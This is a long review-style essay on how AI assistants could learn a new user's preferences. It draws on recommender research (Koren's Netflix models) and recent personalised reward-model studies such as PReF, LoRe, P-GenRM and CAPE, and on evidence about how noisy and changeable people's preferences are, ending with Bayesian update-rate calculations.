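The studies of new users mostly treat taste as fixed. Koren used more than 100 million Netflix ratings from 1999 to 2005 to model how it changes, and split each user's rating habits into three parts:

b_u(t) = b_u + α_u · dev_u(t) + b_u,t

The first part stays constant. The second changes slowly with dev_u(t), which measures how far day t is from the user's average rating date. The third applies to a single day and might reflect the user's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another household member using the account. Koren split each of the user's taste numbers in p_u into the same three parts.

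The single-day part mattered most. In a model without the match term, adding slow change reduced the error from 0.9771 to 0.9731, and then adding the single-day part reduced it to 0.9605, a gain about three times as large. In the full model, allowing for time reduced the error from 0.8911 to 0.8799.

Suppose Ruth joins the film site after her bad shift and rates ten films, each one star below what other people gave it. Koren's fitting method splits the missing star equally between Ruth's lasting tendency to rate low and an effect of that evening, because it penalises large values of both equally. Rating ten more films the same night would hardly change the split. If her ratings on four later evenings are ordinary, the lasting part shrinks to about a sixth of a star, ignoring slow change for simplicity. The system keeps the low ratings on record but now attributes most of the missing star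 to that one evening.

Koren also tried simply reducing the weight of ratings as they aged, at various rates. Predictions were best when old ratings kept their full weight. Many old preferences still held, and each person had given too few ratings to discount any of them. Old ratings also helped show which films were related, which improved predictions for everyone else.

A five-year-old preference may still deserve less weight than yesterday's. When Koren's item-item model predicted what a user would like now, it reduced the weight of that user's ratings as they aged, at a rate it learned for each user. It still gave old ratings full weight when learning how films relate to each other. Accounting for rating age this way reduced the model's error from 0.9002 to 0.8885. An assistant that keeps notes on one person has less use for old evidence about other people, but it has just as little data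 about her. It should probably keep the January remark with its date and give it less weight, rather than delete it.

### What carries over to assistants

Starting from a sensible default and moving away from it as evidence arrives should work for assistants too, as should choosing questions that divide people and that the user can answer. Asking Ruth whether she would still repair a kettle if she could easily afford a new one would reveal more than asking whether she likes good value, because almost everyone does. The *Star Trek* result is a warning for an assistant whose user talks to it about little except train tickets.

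The figure of about ten ratings doesn't carry over easily to an AI assistant. A film site has a fixed catalogue, and thousands of people have rated the same films, so the site can compare each of Ruth's ratings with theirs. An assistant's possible answers are open-ended, and nobody else has received exactly the answer she got about her kettle. If she likes it, the assistant has to work out whether she liked it for being short, for being blunt or for saving her money before it can use that preference in other answers. The assistant might learn from ten signals how long her answers should be, but nothing about what she wants from a holiday.

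An assistant's mistakes also do more harm than a recommender's. A bad film wastes an evening, and the user's rating helps correct the error. If an assistant wrongly decides that Ruth values thrift above comfort, that belief can affect its advice on train tickets, mattresses and back care. She may never see the options it left out, so she can't correct the belief by rating them. Experiments are riskier too. A film site can test a user's taste by adding one documentary to a row of comedies, but an assistant shouldn't test whether Ruth likes reassurance by playing down a worrying mole.

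Recommenders also learn to predict choices, but as with Ruth's lentil curries, a correct prediction doesn't reveal the value behind the choice. The recommender also influences some of those choices. Koren cites a figure that 60% of Netflix's rentals resulted from its suggestions.

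## How few answers does a language model need from a new user?

Unlike a film site, an assistant has to score answers that nobody has rated before. Developers do this for people in general with a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and outputs a score. They train the reward model on many people's comparisons of pairs of answers, then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

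The obvious way to personalise this is to train a separate reward model on Ruth's choices alone. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on one user's choices needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. At five comparisons a week, Ruth would need about two years, and some of her early answers would be out of date by the end. The model needs so many because it has to learn from her alone both what makes an answer formal or concise and whether she likes such answers. Other people's choices can teach it what makes an answer formal or concise.

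### Building one person's scores from shared parts

Shenfeld and colleagues call their method PReF. It uses the same base functions for every user. Each base function reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number, such as how concise the answer is. A user's reward is a weighted sum of these numbers:

r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(x, y)

The φs are the base functions and the λs are the user's weights. Koren's match term for films has the same form, but here a neural network computes the φ values from the text, so the system can score new answers. Suppose Ruth's weights are 1.2 for concision and −0.5 for formality. If answer A is one point more concise and one point more formal than answer B, its total score is 0.7 higher, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.7)), or 67%, that she picks A.

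The system learns the base functions from the training users' choices. It starts with a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in the table. The system then adjusts the functions and the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as it can. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 name the patterns, and its labels included "Informal vs. Formal". With 40 answers per user, more than six base functions brought little further improvement.

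For a new user, the functions stay fixed and the system estimates only the weights. It looks for the weights that maximise

Σ log P(the choice she made) − (β/2)(λ₁² + … + λ_J²)

The sum favours weights that make her choices probable. The second term, called regularisation, penalises large weights. Suppose Ruth's first three comparisons each differ only in conciseness, by one point, and she picks the concise answer every time. Without the penalty, the best-fitting weight would be infinite, and the system would predict that she always picks the concise answer. With β set to 1, the weight is 0.88, and the system predicts that she will pick it 71% of the time.

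### Choosing the next question

PReF then asks about whatever is most uncertain in its estimate of her weights. In the simple case where each comparison varies only one base function, it starts with β units of information about each function and adds p(1 − p)d² for every past comparison, where d is how far the two answers differed on that function and p is the predicted probability of her choice. Suppose β is 1, and ten comparisons have each differed by one point in length and added about 0.2 units. The system now has about 3 units of information about length and 1 about formality. Uncertainty is proportional to one over the square root of the information, which is 0.58 for length and 1 for formality. So the system writes two answers that differ mainly in formality and asks which she prefers.

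In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that 10 to 20 questions are enough to estimate a user's weights. With fewer than ten answers from a user, PReF was 10–15% better than a single shared reward model at distinguishing preferred responses from rejected ones. On a dataset of simulated users with style preferences, PReF's responses beat the unpersonalised ones 77% of the time after five comparisons, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty.

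### Tests with real people

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to 30 prompts. The system learned from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, one answer was the default from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and the other was a version revised to suit the volunteer. The volunteers chose the personalised answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

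This is good evidence that people liked the revised answers, but weaker evidence that the personalisation was the reason. The study did not show volunteers answers tailored to somebody else. If most volunteers liked livelier answers than GPT-4o's default, for example, making the answers livelier for everyone could have won many of the same comparisons. Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. All the volunteers were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering.

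*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a closely related method, at first seemed to do even better with real users. It also learns shared base functions and then fits only a new user's weights, but the weights must be non-negative and add up to one. To represent a user who dislikes humour, the system therefore needs another function that favours serious answers, because it can't give humour a negative weight. The researchers tested LoRe on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from language models, often on controversial subjects. They reported 71% accuracy for new users with about four examples each, compared with 61% for one shared model.

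That result has not held up. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to LoRe's developers, a bug in the released data-processing code affected the published figures. On corrected data from 200 people in another dataset, Community Alignment, LoRe was about three points less accurate than the general reward model it started from. It had memorised its training data, getting 99.5% of those comparisons right but only 61% of new ones.

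Eldagla and colleagues then built a version that splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. The shared part improved accuracy by three points. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, even for people who had made more than 250 comparisons. For 60 new users, fitting personal weights to five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared part alone, and fitting them to 50 comparisons did no better than the shared part alone.

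Their method can find personal differences that are strong enough. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. Real preferences may be weaker, or may take a form that a weighted sum can't capture. The result still casts doubt on PReF's success with PRISM, because Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model play the PRISM participants and make most of the choices. A simulated user who follows a written profile is much more consistent than a person.

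### Learning from three choices

A reward model can also use a person's choices without fitting any weights. P-GenRM (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a language model that reads a few of the user's past choices and writes a description of what the user seems to want. It turns the description into weighted criteria for the current question and scores each answer against them. Zhang and colleagues tested it on data from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. On the same data, an ordinary reward model trained on the whole population, with no information about the individual, reached 67.2% accuracy.

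| Past comparisons per user | P-GenRM's accuracy | Difference from the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | −7.4 points |
| 2 | 64.6% | −2.6 points |
| 3 | 72.7% | +5.5 points |
| 4 | 72.5% | +5.3 points |

With one or two comparisons, personalisation did worse than ignoring the individual. Zhang and colleagues think this is because one choice may be a one-off and two can't establish a pattern. They think three comparisons are the fewest that let the model check whether a person is consistent, and that further ones mainly make the results steadier.

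Accuracy could still rise slowly between four and twenty comparisons, because each figure in the table has a standard error of about two points and the test stopped at four. The levelling off at three may still be real, for two reasons. The model is given a random selection of past choices, and a fourth choice about music may not help it judge an answer about tax. A written description also tends to capture the obvious traits first, such as wanting practical detail, and more examples of the same traits add little.

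A more capable general model doesn't necessarily solve this. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well models judge which answers suit a particular user. The best frontier model, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain, and larger reward models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

### Five questions and a guess about the rest

An assistant could ask Ruth what she wants instead of showing her pairs of answers, but most of the things it could ask about don't matter to her. In the tests in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), each task had 20 to 30 criteria, such as tone, technical terms or worked examples, and a user cared about only two to four of them. If three out of 25 criteria matter to Ruth, five random questions will miss all three about half the time.

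The CAPE system uses each answer to infer the new user's preferences on other criteria too. It learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then keeps a probability distribution over the user's whole profile and updates it by Bayes' rule after each of five questions.

One version of CAPE sorts people into types, which makes the update easy to do by hand. Suppose 30% of people who ask medical questions are specialists and 70% are lay readers. Among specialists, 80% want technical terms and 90% want long answers. Among lay readers, the figures are 20% and 30%. Before asking Ruth anything, the system calculates the chance that she wants a long answer as 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 48%.

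It asks about technical terms, and Ruth says yes. Bayes' rule gives

P(specialist | yes) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 63%

The chance that she wants a long answer is now 0.63 × 0.9 + 0.37 × 0.3 = 68%, although nobody has asked her about length. If she answers the next question by saying she wants short answers, the chance that she is a specialist drops to 20%, below where it started.

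CAPE asks the question whose answer should be most informative about the rest of the user's profile. Choosing questions this way saves only about one question in six compared with asking at random. Most of the benefit comes from information about which preferences tend to occur together. When Bose and colleagues removed that information, the results improved very slowly as CAPE asked more questions.

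On a scale where a generic answer scores 0 and an answer written with the user's full profile scores 100, CAPE averaged 80.8 across medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems. A language model trained to ask questions by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score at the end) averaged 68.5. A single final score doesn't show which of five questions was useful, and on the mathematical problems that model ended up asking everyone the same questions.

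The questions look less valuable when compared with asking nothing and assuming that every user has the average profile, which scored 75.5. CAPE's five questions closed only about a fifth of the gap between that score and the score with the full profile. Most of CAPE's score came from a good prior, as was also true for film recommendations.

Language models without special training often give worse answers after asking users what they want. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) told 21 models to spend up to five turns finding out a simulated user's preferences before answering. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task type (29%), the resulting answers suited users less well on average than generic ones. The models asked only about 1.4 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. Correctness also fell, from 65.2% with no personalisation to 60.1% after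 asking. It was 61.8% even when the models received the user's full profile at the start, so some of the loss came from trying to satisfy preferences while solving the problem. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones may ask better questions.

### Using what a person has already written

Some users have left plenty of evidence, in their past writing, before they answer any questions. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) put some of a user's past writing, or a summary of it, into a language model's prompt and had the model write 64 candidate answers. A small neural network then picked one. The network needs no comparisons or ratings from the user, because it learns from other examples to predict which candidate will share the most wording with what the user wrote.

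Across nine datasets, including headlines, tweets and reviews, it picked better candidates than four general reward models more than 200 times its size. On the review datasets, where users had a median of eight or nine past reviews, it also beat versions of PReF and LoRe that had labelled comparisons for each user, though one other method that used such labels did slightly better.

Ma and colleagues then had each method pick candidates using data from the wrong user. The scores barely changed, even for their own network. They conclude that most of the personalisation happened earlier, when the language model read the user's profile and wrote the candidates. An assistant with good notes about a user may therefore gain little from also fitting weights to that user's choices.

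These scores measure overlap in wording, and nobody asked the users whether they liked the results. The approach suits tasks such as drafting Ruth's emails in her own style more than answering her questions, because someone who writes long, chatty emails may still want two-line answers.

### What ten answers can cover

The small numbers in these studies mostly measure how quickly a system can learn a user's preferences about style. PReF's test with volunteers used base functions learned from simulated users whose preferences differed on length, formality, humour, engagement, politeness, enthusiasm and confidence. CAPE and PrefDisco tested preferences about how to explain an answer. Ruth could answer all these questions without revealing that she cares about waste. If no base function measures whether an answer saves money, PReF can't give her a weight for thrift, however many comparisons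 she makes.

Results are weaker on more value-laden material. On PRISM, which covers many controversial topics, P-GenRM beat the shared reward model by only two points, compared with 5.5 on Chatbot Arena. The two datasets differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that values are harder to learn than style. Still, none of these studies shows that ten answers are enough to learn what a person values.

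They also do not show that the preferences last. The volunteers in PReF's test made their 15 learning choices and 15 test choices in one session. If Ruth had taken part on the evening of her bad shift, the system would have learned that she wanted blunt answers, and her next 15 choices would have confirmed it. This would have counted as a success even if she had wanted something gentler by morning. CAPE's simulated users have fixed preferences, and Bose and colleagues say the system does not address learning across sessions.

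A designer could have the assistant ask its questions on several days, spaced well apart, because answers from one evening all reflect the same mood. The assistant can still use the first few answers immediately, as long as it treats them as provisional.

Even a lasting preference may apply to only one kind of task. Li and colleagues give the example of a woman who wants technical terms when studying for a medical exam and plain language when she is the patient in an emergency. Bose and colleagues therefore treat each new task as a cold start, even for someone with a long history. Users would soon tire of answering five questions before every task, so an assistant has to work out which earlier answers still apply.

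### People unlike the rest

Shared structure reduces the number of questions needed by assuming that a new user resembles earlier ones. Ruth, a nurse, may want clinical terms in a two-line answer. In the worked example, her yes to technical terms raised the system's estimate that she wanted a long answer from 48% to 68%, so the question made its prediction about length worse. When she corrected it, the system classified her as probably a lay reader. It would keep her two stated preferences, but it would now predict the rest mostly from people who know much less medicine than she does.

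Rare preferences can also disappear when the system learns its base functions. A method that keeps only the six or eight patterns that explain the most variation will tend to drop one that matters to 2% of users. Those users can answer every question honestly and still get a profile that leaves out what they care about most. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly suggest that the seven style traits may not have included anything that would improve on the default answer for their indifferent volunteers.

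This problem is worse when one group dominates the training data. According to *PAFO* (2026), a personalised reward model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority's preferences and to model less common ones poorly. The paper's remedy is to continue training a copy of the model on data from the minority group. This requires developers to know during training who belongs to that group, and the method does little for someone whose combination of preferences is unusual in every group.

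Adding scores based on similar users helps only in moderation. P-GenRM can score an answer several times for the user and average in scores based on similar people. With 16 scorings for the user, accuracy was 75.9% with eight similar people but fell to 72.6% with 16. With eight similar people and no scorings for the user, accuracy was 66.9%, slightly below that of the shared model that ignored individual differences.

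A system can be as accurate for users in small groups as for those in large ones. Zhang and colleagues sorted PRISM users into groups with between 18 and 930 samples each, and P-GenRM's average accuracy was almost the same whether they counted every group equally or every sample equally. Accuracy still ranged from 58% in the worst group to 75% in the best. Someone unlike all the groups would go into the nearest one, whose average wouldn't show how badly the system served that person.

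An assistant can look for this problem by checking its predictions against the user's later choices. If the personal profile predicts them no better than the shared model does, the assistant should stop relying on the profile and ask an open question, such as what the user would change about its answers. Written instructions can do worse than comparisons. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulation of PRISM users, answers based on participants' own written instructions beat the default 62% of the time, while PReF's answers beat it 80% of the time after ten comparisons. But a user can describe in writing a preference that no base function covers. Ruth, for example, can ask for clinical terms in two lines without waiting for the system to find other people who want the same.

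## How noisy are people's preferences, and how fast do they change?

A user's first ten or twenty answers can't show whether she will want the same things in three months. Telling noise from drift requires knowing how often people contradict themselves when their preferences haven't changed, and how often their preferences do change. To estimate either, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions more than once.

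### Rating the same film twice

In *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009), 118 people rated the same 100 films in three rounds. A person's ratings of the same film typically differed between rounds by 0.56 to 0.82 stars (again a root-mean-square), depending on the comparison. Some people may have reconsidered a film between rounds, but the rounds were so close together that most of the difference is probably noise.

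Both ratings in each comparison are noisy, so the noise in a single rating is smaller than the noise in their difference by a factor of √2, or about 0.39 to 0.58 stars. Koren's full model of Netflix ratings had an error of 0.88 stars. If Netflix customers were about as inconsistent as these participants, between 20% and 43% of that model's squared error was noise that no system could have predicted. If Ruth gives a film four stars in January and three in March, the assistant learns almost nothing about whether her taste has changed.

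### Choosing the same patient twice

Film ratings might be noisy because little depends on them. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues involved more serious choices, though the patients were hypothetical. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two patients described by eight features, such as years of life gained, number of dependents and past drinking. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The software shuffled the features and the patients' positions each time so that participants wouldn't recognise the pairs. Sessions were about two days apart, and all five took a little over eight days on average and up to two weeks. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. These participants were probably more careful than the average user of an assistant.

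For each repeated pair of patients, Keswani and colleagues measured how often a participant went against their own more frequent choice. On average, participants did so in 6% to 20% of their answers, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the two patients had the same number of advantages.

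These percentages are lower than the chance that two of a person's answers to the same question disagree. A person who chooses patient A eight times and patient B twice counts as changing 20% of the time, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of those answers (36%) disagree.

Fixed preferences can produce reversal rates like these. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person whose score for patient A is 1.39 higher than for patient B will pick B 20% of the time, and a difference of 2.75 lowers that to 6%. Keswani and colleagues argue that the reversals are more than random noise, because they were more common when a participant found the choice difficult, weighed more features or took longer to decide. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for their view, since the formula also predicts more reversals when two options have similar scores.

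Their other measure is better at detecting drift. They fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, then checked how often two of a participant's models agreed about 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew. With fixed weights and steady noise, models from sessions a week apart would agree about as well as models from sessions two days apart. The correlation between gap and agreement was only −0.12, so whatever was changing did so slowly, or in only some participants.

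### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median on each measure.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| More consistent | More similar | 147 | Relied on few features, and on fewer over time |
| More consistent | Less similar | 49 | Started with more features, then dropped some |
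| Less consistent | More similar | 55 | Kept using many features with steady weights |
| Less consistent | Less similar | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

Splitting at the median puts about half of the participants on the unstable side however stable their views are, so the 153 people in the last row aren't evidence that 38% of the public has unstable moral views. The groups are more useful for comparing how well a system can learn from different people.

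When a small neural network was trained on 80% of a participant's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people in the last row than for people in the first. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because nobody can reliably predict the answers of a person who would answer differently if asked again. When the network learned from one session and predicted later ones, its errors for the least stable group also rose as more choices went by in three of four comparisons. An assistant that stopped learning after its first week would probably also make more errors over time with such users.

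Pooling everyone's answers didn't solve this. A GPT-2 model trained on the pooled data showed a gap of only 5 points between the two groups, but it made more errors than the personal networks in every group. Each personal network learned from well over a hundred choices, far more than the handful available in the tests by Eldagla and colleagues, where personal weights failed.

### Reflection or fatigue

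A participant might begin by weighing a patient's years of life gained, dependents and drinking, but by the fourth session consider only the first. The system should keep her earlier weights if she got bored and took a shortcut, but use her later ones if she decided after two hundred cases that drinking shouldn't count.

Her choices in the fourth session would be the same whether she had stopped caring or made up her mind. Collecting more of them would give a more precise estimate of her new weights without showing why she adopted them. Response times don't distinguish the two explanations either, because people speed up in both cases. The two-day gaps are evidence against ordinary tiredness, which should wear off between sessions, but not against boredom with the study.

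Keswani and colleagues suggest that some participants whose weights kept shifting may not have formed a view yet, so the system should keep asking them. Others may prefer to judge each case on its own, and the system could align with them as they are while pointing out their contradictions.

Asking people for their reasons should help, but their explanations also need checking. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings matched the choices least well among the participants with the most consistent answers, who named more features than they seemed to use, though the difference between groups was borderline. If in June Ruth stops asking for the cheapest train, the assistant could ask her why, but it should still check what she books afterwards.

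### Before and after a planned event

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks, long enough to see what happens to preferences over a season. They wanted their test of whether language models notice outdated preferences to resemble real life. In seven surveys, about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences from 1 to 7. Some were concrete, such as those about food or time of day, and others were closer to values, such as attitudes to risk or to making sacrifices to help others. Participants also forecast their own later ratings.

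At each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and chose six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they reported whether it had happened and rated the six preferences again. Li and colleagues had complete ratings for 470 events that had happened or were under way. They counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points.

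| Minimum movement in a rating | Events after which two to five of six ratings moved that far |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

The main figure is 17.5% (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved did so by 3.6 points on average, the difference between mildly disliking something and liking it a lot. But the main figure depends heavily on the threshold. Li and colleagues chose three points to capture large changes, and a designer who cared about small ones could reasonably use the 69.6% figure instead.

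Some of this movement would have happened without any event. Suppose no preferences changed, but each of the six ratings independently had a 5% chance of moving three or more points because of mood or inattention. About 3% of events would then count as changing preferences. With a 13% chance, the figure would be about 18%, enough to account for the entire result. The 17.5% estimate doesn't subtract such a baseline, so it can't show how much the events themselves changed preferences.

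The published figures hint that ratings moved together. In the events that counted, an average of 2.6 ratings moved by three points or more, compared with about 2.2 expected from independent noise at the 13% level. A real change in someone's life could cause this, but so could a bad mood on the day of one survey or a few participants who rated carelessly throughout.

Cancelled plans would make a useful comparison. If ratings moved as much after a cancelled hiking trip as after one that went ahead, the hiking probably wasn't the cause. Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of their estimate, but their released data identify them. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since a cancelled trip can itself put someone off planning trips.

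The count also leaves out events after which all six ratings moved, to match the HorizonBench software, which changes two to five preferences at a time. Such events are probably rare at the three-point threshold. They may be common at the one-point threshold, where the events that counted already averaged 3.9 moved ratings out of a possible five. The share of events after which at least two ratings moved by one point or more is therefore higher than 69.6%, perhaps much higher.

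Other features of the study probably raise the 17.5% figure. Participants described experiences that were new to them and picked the preferences they thought might be affected, so a randomly chosen preference should change less over an ordinary two weeks. The figure also doesn't show whether the changes lasted, because the ratings were taken within two weeks of the event. The dataset could show this, since it includes later ratings of the same preferences.

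Nearly all the participants were under 40, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Younger people may have more new experiences and less settled tastes than retired people. The effect of the participants' jobs is harder to guess, because people who rate things for a living might be unusually consistent, or they might have learned to get through a questionnaire quickly.

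### A month of scrolling

Recorded behaviour avoids some of the problems with questionnaires. Jiang and colleagues traced how users' engagement with different categories of content rose and fell, using the social-media events used in their test of personalised assistants. Of 1,554 sustained patterns, each for one user and one category, 77% were reinforced (the user kept coming back), 13% faded, 8% were newly emerging, and 1% were short bursts.

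Someone planning a wedding could look at flowers and venues throughout the 30 days of records and stop a week later, so the result doesn't show that about three-quarters of interests are lasting. The low figure for bursts may also be misleading, because the analysis was limited to sustained patterns.

The 13% also isn't a monthly rate at which people lose interest. If 13% of interests disappeared every month, only 19% would survive a year, which is hard to reconcile with Koren's finding that years-old film ratings still helped when given full weight. Brief interests tend to drop out first, so those that remain after a month should last longer on average. Engagement with running videos may also have faded because the feed showed fewer of them.

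The users in this dataset are also composites. To protect privacy, its makers pooled the histories of about ten people with similar interests and drew each synthetic user's events from the pool. If one of the ten gives up running, the pool's engagement with running falls by only about a tenth, and the interest looks stable. Pooling therefore tends to hide the changes that an assistant for one person needs to notice. The figures are better evidence of how attention changes within groups of similar people.

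### Passing states and lasting values

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure how much of what people express in online writing reflects lasting traits and how much reflects momentary states. For each of 1,667 Reddit users, they took three posts from three different forums and had a language model answer psychological questionnaires as if it had written each post. The questionnaires covered 26 dimensions, including the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and benevolence.

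Harry and colleagues calculated the stable share of the variation as

stable share = Var(trait) / (Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error))

The share was 26% to 28%, and they attribute the remaining 72% to 74% to the author's state. But that remainder includes measurement error, as *Personas Are Not People* (2026) also notes. The error could be large. When Harry and colleagues extracted features from each post by two methods, the scores for the same dimension had an average correlation of only 0.06.

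Even the stable share may be mostly error. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that having only three posts per person inflates it, because each person's average still contains chance variation. Taken literally, their description implies that if every score were pure noise with a variance of 1, the averages of three posts would have a variance of 1/3. The apparent stable share would then be (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 25%, which is very close to what they found.

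Another of their results looks close to chance. They sorted each user's three posts into six psychological types. Only 5.3% of users had all three in one type, while 50.7% had them in three different types. Random sorting into six equally common types would give 2.8% and 55.6%.

The scores aren't entirely noise, since posts in a forum about depression scored higher on neuroticism, and posts about personal finance scored higher on security. So the study gives good evidence that context affects how people come across, but much weaker evidence about how stable their values are. Whether the variation comes from Ruth or from the model's reading of her, an assistant can learn little about her values from one conversation.

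Several conversations are more informative than one. Harry and colleagues cite research on personality in which lasting differences between people typically account for 20% to 40% of the variation in momentary behaviour. If that share is s for a single occasion, it is ns / (1 + (n − 1)s) for an average over n occasions. With s at 25%, the share rises to 77% over ten occasions and 87% over twenty. This assumes that the occasions are unrelated and that the lasting differences don't change in the meantime.

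Values look much steadier when measured over years. In *Stability and Change of Basic Personal Values in Early Adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) gave 270 people the same values questionnaire at about ages 20, 24 and 28. Participants who initially cared more about a value than their peers mostly still did eight years later, although the average importance of some values shifted.

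This is compatible with a lot of day-to-day variation. Values questionnaires ask what matters to a person in general, so they leave out most of what is specific to a particular evening. Ruth can be thriftier than most of her friends at 20 and at 28 and still take a taxi home after a bad shift. But a stable ranking of people doesn't show that each person stayed the same. If everyone came to care more about security by the same amount, the ranking wouldn't change, and every assistant that had kept its old estimate would be wrong.

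### Timescales by kind of preference

These studies measure different things, so their percentages aren't comparable. The largest gap concerns how people want an assistant to answer, which is the kind of preference assistants have the most opportunity to learn.

| Kind of preference | Period covered | What the study found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of answer, such as length or bluntness | None | No repeated measurements in these studies | How long a real user's preference lasts |
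| Values as they appear in a single post | From one post to another | At most 26–28% of the variation was stable (Harry and colleagues) | How much of the rest was measurement error |
| Opinion of a particular film | Three rounds of rating | Repeat ratings differed by 0.56–0.82 stars (Amatriain and colleagues) | How much of this was a real change of opinion |
| Moral choices between patients | Up to two weeks | 6–20% of answers went against the person's usual choice (Keswani and colleagues) | Whether changes came from reflection or fatigue, and what happens over months |
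| Everyday preferences linked to a new experience | About two weeks per event, over 13 weeks | Two to five of six ratings moved by three points or more after 17.5% of events (Li and colleagues) | How much was retest noise, and whether the changes lasted |
| Interest in a category of content | 30 days | 77% reinforced, 13% fading, 8% emerging (Jiang and colleagues) | What individual people do, and what happens after a month |
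| Taste in films | Six years | Old ratings were still useful at full weight (Koren) | How long any one taste lasts |
| Diets and other habits with a reason behind them | None | No repeated measurements of how long they last in these studies | Whether the reason, such as health or ethics, predicts how long the habit lasts |
| Basic values | Eight years | People kept roughly the same order relative to their peers (Vecchione and colleagues) | How far one person's values move within a year |

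## How far should one new piece of evidence move the assistant's estimate?

The update rate is the share of the gap between the old estimate and new evidence that an assistant closes at each step. At a rate of 0 it never learns, and at a rate of 1 it bases its estimate only on the user's latest action. Measurements of how long preferences last are patchy, but fairly simple mathematics shows which numbers a designer needs and how much errors in them matter.

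Answer length is a convenient example because it is a number. Suppose, using invented figures, that people want answers of 200 words on average, and that individuals typically differ from that average by 50 words. Suppose also that the length implied by a single signal from Ruth, such as asking the assistant to shorten an answer, typically differs from her lasting preference by 100 words because of her mood, the question or chance.

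### A new user

Before Ruth sends any signals, the assistant's best guess is the average of 200 words, written m below. Let v be the variance between people, which is 50² = 2,500, and r the noise variance of one signal, which is 100² = 10,000. After n signals, their average x has a noise variance of only r/n, because independent errors partly cancel out. If the differences between people and the noise both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule weights each source by one over its variance:

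estimate = [(n/r) · x + (1/v) · m] / [n/r + 1/v]

Multiplying the top and bottom by r, and writing k for r/v, gives

estimate = [n/(n + k)] · x + [k/(n + k)] · m

The weight on Ruth's own data is therefore n/(n + k), where k is the noise variance divided by the variance between people. Here k is 4, so the prior counts for as much as four signals. If Ruth's signals average 100 words, the estimate is 150 words after 4 signals (a weight of 0.5), 120 after 16 (0.8) and 110 after 36 (0.9).

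A k of 4 is plausible for everyday behaviour. The earlier formula for averaging over several occasions, which gave 77% after ten occasions, is equivalent to this one. In it, k is 4 if lasting differences between people account for 20% of the variation on a single occasion, and falls to 1.5 if they account for 40%.

The value of k can be very different for other things. People's home towns vary widely and a plain statement of one contains almost no noise, so k is close to zero and one mention is enough. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* describes an experiment near this extreme, in which participants had to estimate an average with no initial information about it. They behaved as if their prior variance were more than 100 times the noise variance, which makes the best first update rate about 0.99. At the other extreme, nearly everyone wants truthful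 answers, so v is small, k is large, and one remark to the contrary should hardly move the estimate.

*Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) builds the same weighting into an assistant's memory. Its rule is

new belief = (old belief × W + new evidence × S) / (W + S)

W is the weight behind the old belief, and S is the strength of the new evidence. After each update, W grows by S. Starting W at k and setting S to 1 for every signal reproduces n/(n + k). The rule also lets a designer give a clear statement a larger S than a hint.

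Under either version, each signal counts for less than the one before. The nth signal moves the estimate by 1/(n + k) of the gap. With k = 4, that is 20% for the first signal, 7% for the tenth and under 1% for the hundredth. Weighting signals this way is correct only if Ruth's preference never changes. After two years, such an assistant would barely adjust if she started to want longer answers.

### A preference that drifts

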